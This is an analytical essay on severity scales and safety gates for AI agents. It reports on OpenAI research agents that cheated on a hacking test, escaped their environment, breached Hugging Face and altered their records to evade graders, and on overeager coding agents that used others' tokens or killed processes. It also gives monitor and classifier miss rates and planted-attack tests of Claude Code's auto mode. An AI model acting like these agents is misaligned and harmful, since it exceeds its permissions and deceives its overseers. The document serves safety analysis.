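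If the system checked 20 million sessions, it raised one moderate alert in every 20,000. That rate was reassuring about coding agents but was little evidence about the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI's monitoring had focused on coding and not on research workloads such as training runs and capability tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. In effect, the judgment about which models needed monitoring was an earlier gate, and the research model had passed it.

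Research sessions also give agents more reason to misbehave. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents could work for far longer than OpenAI's products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure in some cases fell by a factor of more than 100, so a rate measured in one setting can be wrong by that much in the other.

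Even if the system had been monitoring the Hugging Face agents, its severity levels might have understated the danger. OpenAI reserved the top level for rare and serious misalignment such as "coherent scheming", in which a model pursues a hidden plan of its own. The agents were cheating on a test. Because that motive was fairly ordinary, a grader following OpenAI's definition could have rated their behaviour as moderate even though the potential damage was large.

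A count of alerts can also hide a rise in severity. OpenAI checked one of the training runs that produced the research model for unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during training, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. This is a good use of a retrospective severity scale, although OpenAI only looked for the trend after the breach.

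### Did the models cross the "critical" threshold?

Shortly before the breach, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rated Sol High, but not Critical, in cybersecurity. In tests, Sol could find flaws and parts of the code needed to exploit them, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. In the breach, agents carried out a complete attack on a hardened target, though no one had asked them to.

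In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) quotes several critics who argued that the incident met OpenAI's "critical" threshold. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought it did on a plain reading of the framework. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

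Johnson also saw room for dispute over whether the flaws in this case were severe enough. The framework refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and might require one that gives deep control of a computer's operating system. The agents exploited a flaw of that kind in OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, but it was already publicly known, so it wouldn't satisfy the definition.

The other route to Critical has no such requirement, and the critics' case is stronger there. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the framework's wording. OpenAI could reply that the threshold describes one model, whereas many agents carried out the breach and shared discoveries across separate test runs. If that is OpenAI's reason, it supports changing the test, because companies increasingly use agents in groups, and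 a model that fails the test alone may succeed as part of a group.

Sol's High rating is easier to defend because its agents mostly reused credentials or repeated attacks that the research model's agents had already worked out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* kept the new version of Sol at High. The research model is the harder case. OpenAI stopped all training and use of it on 25 July but seems never to have rated it Critical, since on 1 September the company described another model, Astra, as the first to receive that rating.

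A similar argument arose in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model rated High for cybersecurity. Critics said the company had skipped the misalignment safeguards that its framework requires for wide internal use of such a model. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had not shown this ability. Vague conditions make a requirement difficult to enforce, and people outside the company can't tell whether it failed or didn't apply.

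### Astra and the Critical rating

Astra is a fairer test of the framework than the breach, because OpenAI rated it before release, based on tests. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The model had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

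The rating led to a four-week delay and extra safeguards, but OpenAI still released the model to the public. That fits the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards, though the word "halt" alone might suggest a longer delay.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the protections may also flag legitimate activity as misuse and interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may have to review the flagged action. If customers have connected their own software to the model, the task stops.

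It will be hard to tell whether the Critical rating was correct. If Astra never contributes to a disaster, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may not have been dangerous enough to cause one. Hospitals face the same uncertainty about triage, but they see thousands of patients, while OpenAI had one Critical model.

### California's incident categories

The breach was also hard to classify under state law. California requires developers to report four categories of "critical safety incidents", and New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four categories require actual harm, with minimums ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Those three don't apply because nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial loss was limited.

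The fourth category doesn't require harm, but it has three conditions that an incident must meet together:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, because ExploitGym tests hacking in a closed environment and OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception. OpenAI's later technical report strengthens the case for deception, describing models that tried to erase or alter their records so that the automated graders wouldn't notice the cheating, although there was little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers.

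The last condition is the hardest because it requires a forecast that a company often couldn't make without a full investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting rules shouldn't require companies to already have the information the rules exist to produce. They would have companies report any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in dangerous fields or exposes security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed.

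This would produce many reports of events that would never have led to harm. That seems acceptable here, because a report under the current laws needs little more than a date and a short summary. The same criteria would be much more disruptive if each event stopped a training run.

### The new triggers and the 30-minute rule

In response to the incident, OpenAI plans to use severity levels to gate its work. Under the plan described in the technical report, OpenAI will define which behaviours staff must escalate and what they must do at each level. Examples of these behaviours are an agent trying to get past a boundary, agents coordinating without permission, and an agent defeating another company's security. Training runs will have their own thresholds, which determine whether OpenAI contains a problem immediately, corrects it during the run or waits until the next run.

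These levels depend on what an agent is doing, so staff can apply them before any harm occurs. They also don't depend on the agent's motive, which complicated the earlier top level. The most severe alerts now include violations of a critical security boundary. An agent can commit such a violation whether it is scheming or just trying to finish a test.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page them at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

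The second deadline matters more because staff would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. The deadline might also have limited the damage on 19 July. The first alert came at 12:03, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems at 14:43, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. Even if notification and review had each taken the full 30 minutes, the tests would have been paused at about 13:03.

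One weakness of the rule is that "false positive" is ambiguous. The June alert was accurate, since agents were doing what the security tool had detected, but responders traced it to a test in which agents were supposed to hack. A responder today could still call such an alert a false positive because the hacking was expected. The rule would have worked in June only if staff had understood the term to mean that no boundary had been crossed. The rule also applies only to alerts that the monitors grade as most severe, so a grading error could keep the deadline from starting.

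### A warning more than a day earlier

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote out much of their reasoning plainly, and the monitors check both that reasoning and the agents' actions.

But the test used the same event that shaped the monitor. OpenAI writes that it improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight", so the July incident was bound to be one of the easiest cases for the new system. Detecting it gives a sensitivity of one out of one and does not measure specificity.

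We don't know how many similar signals led to nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI runs 10 million research sessions a year, that ten of them are heading for a serious breach and that the monitor catches nine. If it also raises a false alarm in one harmless session in 10,000, staff will get about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day, and fewer than 1% of alerts will be real. If it does so in one in a million, there will be about ten false alarms a year and almost half of alerts will be real. Either monitor could have given the July warning. Staff would probably follow the 30-minute rule with ten false alarms a year, but with 1,000 they might soon learn to dismiss alerts quickly, much as the on-call staff did in June.

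OpenAI similarly claims that the safeguards in its public products, which it had turned off for the test, would have flagged the models' high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is to be expected, because the test asks models to hack things and the safeguards exist to block hacking. They would presumably also have flagged many sessions in which the agents stayed inside the test environment. A separate tool, which reviews an agent's risky actions before they take effect, would have caught most of the dangerous ones in the sessions OpenAI tried. Those sessions all came from the incident, so this result doesn't include a false alarm rate either.

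Earlier detection also wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the breach, and a team had seen unauthorised internet access more than six weeks before it. Paging staff on about 10 July would have helped only if they had decided differently from their colleagues in June. The change in the default therefore looks more valuable than the extra day.

### What OpenAI had adopted by November 2026

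On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter monitoring and containment. The new monitors read signals from inside the model as it produces each word or part of a word, and add about 20% to the computing cost, according to The Next Web. OpenAI made them compulsory during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for all models at least as capable as Sol. This should cover a model like the one that escaped if OpenAI judges its capability correctly, which it failed to do the first time.

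Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training of their most advanced models. OpenAI was still working on the rules for these documents and called full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, an aspiration.

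Containment had become stricter by 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the current safeguards. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), models train without an internet connection, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The automatic stop needs no severity grade and does not rely on the judgment that went wrong in June. It suits a boundary that no agent has a good reason to cross, because almost any alert there justifies a pause.

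Other alerts still need grading. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring that run before a person responds, and lists three ways of testing them: recorded incidents and simulated attacks, deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors, and audits of current internal traffic. The audits are the most useful for estimating the false alarm rate. In November OpenAI brought in four outside organisations to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They could check the false alarm rate without relying on OpenAI's own account of its worst incident.

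## Claude Code's automatic permission check

OpenAI couldn't learn from replaying the July breach how often its monitoring would raise false alarms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a false alarm rate for a narrower gate. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. It originally asked for approval before most of these actions. Users approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic worried that many had stopped reading them. Some users had turned the requests off.

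In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, decides whether a risky action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design and gives the first error rates. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by late November.

### What the incident log contributed

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one entry an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and in another an agent tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes similar events. The model once found someone else's GitHub token and used it to log in. Another time it treated a process it had started as broken and shut down all the user's processes on that system.

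Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, because the agent works on the user's task but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic tuned auto mode to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy, because it had real examples of both.

The log supplied kinds of action to block, not severity grades. The first version of auto mode had more than twenty blocking rules in four groups:

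- destroying data irreversibly or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- trusting things without good reason, such as code from an outside source
- skipping review or interfering with other people's work.

Severity clearly influenced these rules, but the classifier doesn't compare a severity score with a cut-off. A score would not be enough, as one logged example shows. Programmers keep separate lines of work in "branches", with copies on their own computers and on a shared server. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only the local copies.

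If the user had named those same branches on the server and asked the agent to delete them, the command and the lost data would have been identical. Both deletions would get the same grade on a severity scale, but only the unrequested one would be misbehaviour. A gate that used severity alone would have to block both or allow both. A gate can also check authorisation before the agent acts, because the user's request is already on record.

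### Two stages and their error rates

Auto mode generally allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, without running the classifier. When an action needs review, the classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. The action runs if the classifier allows it. Otherwise, the classifier evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final.

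The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the classifier less accurate. The classifier had the fewest misses when it received only the agent's actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

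| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, so the false alarm rate of 0.4% is fairly precise for people like them. The miss rate of 17% is much less certain because it is based on nine of 52 actions, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage and compare designs, which probably makes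 the classifier look a little better than it is.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history on the server. A more accurate severity grade would not have prevented these misses. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

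Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that has tested auto mode, also treats consent as an unsolved problem. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) asks what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that runs for hours or days. Anthropic's current documentation requires an approval to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and an approval normally covers only one action. This requirement addresses the right mistake, but the 17% figure dates from March and doesn't measure how reliably the current classifier applies the requirement.

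### A million actions

If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a million actions would include 100 dangerous ones. At these error rates, auto mode would block about 83 of them and allow 17. It would also block 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000. About one block in 49 would therefore be correct, a positive predictive value of 2%.

This classifier is very good by the standards of the earlier cases. Its likelihood ratio is about 208, compared with 5.4 for American ambulance crews using the field triage rules. But it would need a ratio of about 10,000 for half its blocks to be correct at this base rate, which would mean one false alarm in every 12,000 harmless actions.

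The positive predictive value would stay near 2% whether auto mode missed 9 or 30 of the 100 dangerous actions, but it would rise to about 17% if one action in 1,000 were dangerous.

The base rate is unknown, but two studies give some idea of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and a model classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. Most of those were presumably intended, like an email to a customer, so the share of dangerous, unauthorised actions is probably much lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of that data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening review or monitoring without permission. If each of those sessions contained one such action, and sessions averaged 200 actions, the rate would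 be close to one in 10,000. The 200 figure is a guess, and auto mode also blocks many other kinds of action, so these studies show only that the assumed base rate is plausible.

A positive predictive value of 2% is tolerable here because a false alarm causes little disruption. The agent is told that its action was blocked and usually finds another way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

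The low value means a count of blocks is poor evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". At the assumed base rate, nearly all of those blocks would be false alarms.

### People and auto mode on the same commands

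Before making auto mode the default in August, Anthropic compared it with human review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode. The table is calculated from Anthropic's published counts.

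| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers' block rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

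People might be more careful with their own work than the testers, who had nothing of their own at risk. Still, real users were approving 97% of requests by then, so inattention isn't confined to the study. The 89% may slightly overstate auto mode's performance, because the commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, while real overeager actions often look like sensible problem-solving.

The study also measured only sensitivity, so judging auto mode requires the false alarm rate from March as well. Together, the two results are good evidence that auto mode is safer than a person who clicks through hundreds of requests, but they don't show that it is safer than a person who reads each one carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

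### A severity scale that checks the gate

Anthropic used a numerical severity scale only after sessions had ended. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from account holders who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session's harm from 0 to 10. A 0 was a fully reversible action on the user's own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a live database was a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code was a 10. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

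Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or above in severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Here the severity scale was used only to evaluate auto mode's decisions about which actions to block. The classifier never received the scores, so they played no part in those decisions. Trauma researchers use the Injury Severity Score in the same way. This is a reasonable use of a retrospective scale, but it doesn't show whether a score given before an action would predict harm.

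This comparison is weaker than the one with testers because its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If there were 100,000 sessions in each mode and the systems flagged 1,000 from each, the flagged sessions would include 63 manual and 24 auto-mode sessions with serious unrequested harm. But if the systems flagged 3,000 of the auto-mode sessions, the 2.4% would come to 72, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Both figures also leave out harm in sessions the systems never flagged.

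Users, or their employers, had also chosen which mode to use. Someone who followed Anthropic's advice would keep manual approval for work on live systems, where a mistake is most likely to score 7 or more. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people reviewed commands as well as auto mode did. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because it lets agents work longer and so gives them more chances to do damage. The tester study avoids this problem by giving people and auto mode the same commands. It makes the direction of the difference believable, but its size in real use remains uncertain.

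The grades also depend on which model gives them. For *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), Apollo Research planted failures in 2,904 coding sessions and had 16 models grade the sessions from 1 to 10. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process, making changes to live data that were hard to reverse. Apollo's reference grade was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, two newer Claude models gave it a 5, and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. With a cut-off at 7, the choice of grader would decide whether this session counted as serious.

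Part of Sonnet 4.6's stated reason for its 2 was that the fix was correct and the process had finished without errors. This looks a lot like outcome bias, although one example can't establish it. The reference grades also came from models, which had been told about the planted failures, so Apollo's study measures agreement with a careful procedure, not with actual losses.

A grader that was equally lenient towards both modes would lower both of Anthropic's percentages but not necessarily change which was higher. A difference that appears at every severity level is also unlikely to result from the choice of cut-off. A grader that treated the two modes differently would be a bigger problem. For example, it might judge an action less harshly because the transcript showed that the user had approved it, and the true gap would then be larger than the reported one.

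Anyone can turn a severity scale into a yes-or-no decision by choosing a cut-off, such as 7, as Apollo Research points out. However, Apollo's graders had read each session to the end, while a gate has to decide before the session ends.

### Tests with planted attacks

Apollo also spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to find the classifier's weaknesses. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested auto mode on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the attacks that the old version had caught.

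For the two sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied, so the results on the second set are better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. If the old version had missed 12% of the second set, the reported changes would lower that rate to about 8%. Anthropic's August article gives no new false alarm rate, and some of the gain could have come from blocking more actions in general. Anthropic also warns against taking 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

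Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested resistance to hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test provides little evidence about the gate.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) reports far more misses on deliberately ambiguous tasks than Anthropic found, and attributes the difference to the workload, not to errors in Anthropic's figures. A company whose staff give agents vague instructions should therefore expect a higher miss rate than one whose staff specify what an agent may change.

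## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. LR is the likelihood ratio, or how much more often a gate flags harmful cases than harmless ones.

| What is rated | When, and from what information | Outcome used to check it | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured people (field triage rules) | At the scene, from vital signs, visible injuries and how the injury happened | Injury Severity Score of 16 or more | 66% | 88% | 5.4 |
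| Emergency patients (Emergency Severity Index, levels 1 and 2) | On arrival, from a nurse's assessment | A critical intervention | 66% | 83% | 4.0 |
| Software flaws (CVSS of 9 or more) | At disclosure, from technical features | Attacks already recorded by Symantec | 48% | 87% | 3.6 |
| Abuse by partners (DASH, high grade) | At the police visit, mainly from the victim's answers | Serious harm within a year | 6% | 97% | 1.6 |
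| Aviation events (Event Risk Classification) | Afterwards, from reports of the event | None tested | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI incidents (MIT's tracker) | Afterwards, mostly from news reports | None tested | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI models (OpenAI's thresholds) | Before release, from tests and expert judgement | None, as harm on that scale hasn't happened | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
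| AI agents' actions (Claude Code's auto mode) | Before the action runs, from the user's messages and the agent's actions | People's judgement that the action was overeager | 83% | 99.6% | 208 |

The figures come from Newgard and colleagues for field triage, Sax and colleagues for the Emergency Severity Index, Allodi and Massacci for CVSS, Turner and colleagues for DASH, and Anthropic for auto mode. People can apply all five of these tools in advance. The two scales in the table that grade past events have no published test of whether they predict harm.

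The likelihood ratios aren't directly comparable because the outcomes differ so much. Auto mode's ratio of 208 is probably also partly due to how Anthropic chose its test cases. Fuller and colleagues took patients with and without serious injuries from the same stream of ambulance calls, because choosing the two groups separately can bias the results. Anthropic chose its harmless and dangerous actions separately, and dangerous actions that people notice may be the easiest for a classifier to catch.

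### Why a good grading feature can be a poor warning

Suppose the invented company logs 200 incidents in a year, 100 severe and 100 mild, and its safety team looks for features that distinguish them. The action touched customer records (feature F) in 80 of the severe incidents and 20 of the mild ones. The agent was retrying a command that had just failed (feature G) in 50 severe incidents and 50 mild ones.

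F is very useful for grading incidents, because 80% of incidents with F are severe, compared with only 20% of those without it. G is useless for grading, because half the incidents are severe whether or not G is present. A team with only the log would probably base its gate on F and ignore G.

The company's agents took a million actions that year. F was present in 50,000 of them and G in 1,000.

| | Feature F | Feature G |
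|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents | 80 | 50 |
| Mild incidents | 20 | 50 |
| Share of these incidents that were severe | 80% | 50% |
| All actions with the feature | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that such an action does any harm | 0.2% | 10% |
| Chance that such an action does severe harm | 0.16% | 5% |

G is the better warning of severe harm, even though it was useless for grading incidents. A gate that stopped every action with G would prevent severe harm once in 20 stops, compared with once in 625 for F. But it would miss half of the severe incidents, while a gate on F would miss only a fifth, so the company might block actions with G and run a quick automatic check on those with F. The company couldn't work this out from the 200 incidents alone, because they don't show how often F and G appear in the 999,800 actions that went well.

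The chance of severe harm is the product of two probabilities:

P(severe harm | feature) = P(harm | feature) × P(severe | harm, feature).

For F this is 0.2% × 80%, and for G it is 10% × 50%. Past incidents alone can provide only the last term, severity given that harm occurred, but a gating decision requires the probability of harm given what is visible beforehand.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, similarly split expected loss into three factors that they multiply together: the probability that a system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm given how automated the system is, and the average severity of that harm. Separating them is useful because a company can reduce the first by testing its software and the second by making the system easier to stop.

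Their main example, though, derives a probability from a single disaster. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah treated that loss as the expected loss, assumed a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm, and concluded that the release had about a 98% chance of failing. If that rate held for all the firm's releases, nearly all of them would have failed. Estimating the actual chance of failure would require knowing how many releases went well.

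The missing failure rate affects which safeguards are worth buying. Srivastava and Sah suppose that better oversight would cut the chance of harm after a failure from 90% to 15%. If one release in 1,000 fails, the better oversight saves an average of $375,000 per release, so a safeguard costing $5 million a year pays for itself at 14 releases a year. If one in 100,000 fails, the safeguard pays for itself only at more than 1,300 releases a year.

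### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists call this problem selection on the dependent variable, as when someone tries to explain revolutions by studying only countries that had one. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three.

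Managers made the same mistake the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. On several earlier flights, heat had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, managers considering whether temperature mattered compared only the flights with damage. Those flights had joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern, but including the undamaged flights gives a very different result.

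| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

The commission concluded that damage was almost certain below 65°F. Only four flights had launched below that temperature, which is too few to justify that much confidence, and the commission chose its comparison knowing how the launch had ended. But if temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The managers could have made this comparison before the launch by including the flights on which nothing had gone wrong.

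A company with no record of harmless actions might use its mild incidents as a comparison group instead. Similarly, road safety researchers, who often have data only on drivers in serious crashes, compare drivers who were responsible for a crash with drivers who were not. This works if the blameless drivers are a random sample of everyone on the road. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (Dufournet, Lanoy and colleagues, 2016) showed that the method can't recover a factor's true effect on the odds of causing a crash, because speed also affects how severe a crash is. *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer* (2018) concluded that such studies probably underestimate the danger of alcohol, since drinking makes people more likely to drive fast.

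Mild incidents are an even worse substitute, because an action has to do some harm to count as one. Comparing severe incidents with mild ones made G look irrelevant.

England's trauma registry includes only patients who died, needed critical care or specialist transfer, or stayed in hospital for more than 72 hours. Fuller and colleagues therefore started from 47,513 injured people whom ambulances had taken to hospital, and used the registry only to identify those who were seriously hurt. One review they cite found sensitivities from 10% to 100%, and they blame some of the disagreement among earlier studies on samples drawn from registries.

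### Other ways a scale loses validity

Even with a complete record of harmless cases, a severity grade may depend on information that doesn't exist yet, as the Injury Severity Score does. But some facts that an investigator would record after an incident are just as easy for a gate to check beforehand. Before an agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, auto mode's classifier is now told whether any exist. Anthropic also made the classifier check whether code is going to a public or a private destination.

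Knowing the outcome can also distort the ratings used to train a gate, as it distorted the Dutch doctors' judgements of care. Some of Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions are less exposed to this bias because employees refused them before they ran. Others were flagged later, by people who may have known what happened next.

A score that leaves out probability, as CVSS does, works better when severity and probability rise together. They tend to for software flaws, because attackers prefer serious ones, but accidents may well follow the opposite pattern. People usually take more care with a live database than with a test copy, so the actions that could do the most harm may be the least likely to go wrong. If so, a gate based on severity alone would concentrate on some of the safest actions. Nobody appears to have measured this relationship for AI agents.

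Unknown exposure is the main weakness of AI incident counts. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States, matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general reports, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They estimate that the number of Americans using chatbots each week grew from about 34 million to 243 million over the two years. Exposure is even harder to estimate for deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they note that failed attacks go unreported.

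Changing conditions can alter what a score means even if nobody changes the scale. The trauma tool that Fuller and colleagues prefer has a likelihood ratio of 8.0 for people aged 65 or over but only 1.8 for people with stab wounds and other penetrating injuries. A flagged patient has a 13% chance of serious injury in the older group and a 9% chance in the penetrating-injury group, although serious injuries are more than twice as common in the second group overall. Over recent decades, English trauma services have seen a growing number of older people hurt in falls, so the average accuracy of their triage rules has probably shifted. The mix of tasks people give AI agents can change within months.

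Finally, a gate can alter the outcomes that people use to judge it, as triage levels do. Blocking an action has a stronger effect, because the outcome never happens. Suppose the invented company starts blocking every action with feature G. The next year's log will contain about 100 incidents instead of 200, none of them with G. A new analyst who sees only that log could reasonably conclude that G is harmless and remove the rule.

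### Where a retrospective scale helps

A retrospective scale works well for measuring the outcomes that a separate tool tries to predict. *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model* uses the Injury Severity Score this way, and Anthropic uses its harm scale this way for auto mode. The person or system grading the harm should know as much as possible about it, but ideally not what the gate predicted.

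Incident logs are also useful for identifying hazards. A single incident proves that something can happen, though not how often. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent tried to share a script through a public website, and auto mode's rules cover this kind of leak. The classifier later stopped another agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive and was about to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The log was useful here because it described an action that a classifier could recognise in advance, regardless of the first incident's severity grade. Anthropic chose the second example because it ended well, so it is not evidence of how often the rule works.

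Severity grades can be used directly to gate decisions when the harm is much the same each time and is visible beforehand. Publishing a company's passwords is serious whichever agent does it, and anyone can check the destination before the upload. Anthropic designed the auto mode classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Deleting a file is different because the harm can range from nothing to the loss of a customer's only records.

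### Whether severity should decide when harm is catastrophic

Someone could accept all this for ordinary accidents and still object that catastrophes are different. It seems reckless to wait for a good estimate of the odds before blocking an action that might kill thousands of people.

The arithmetic partly supports this view. If only expected harm matters, a gate should block an action when the probability of disaster multiplied by its cost exceeds the cost of blocking. If a disaster would cost $10 billion and each block costs $1,000 in delays, blocking is worthwhile at any probability above one in 10 million. Few people could confidently put the risk of a plausible disaster below that, so in practice the decision depends on severity. The argument is stronger if the harm is irreversible or would destroy the company, because many uneventful years can't make up for one such loss.

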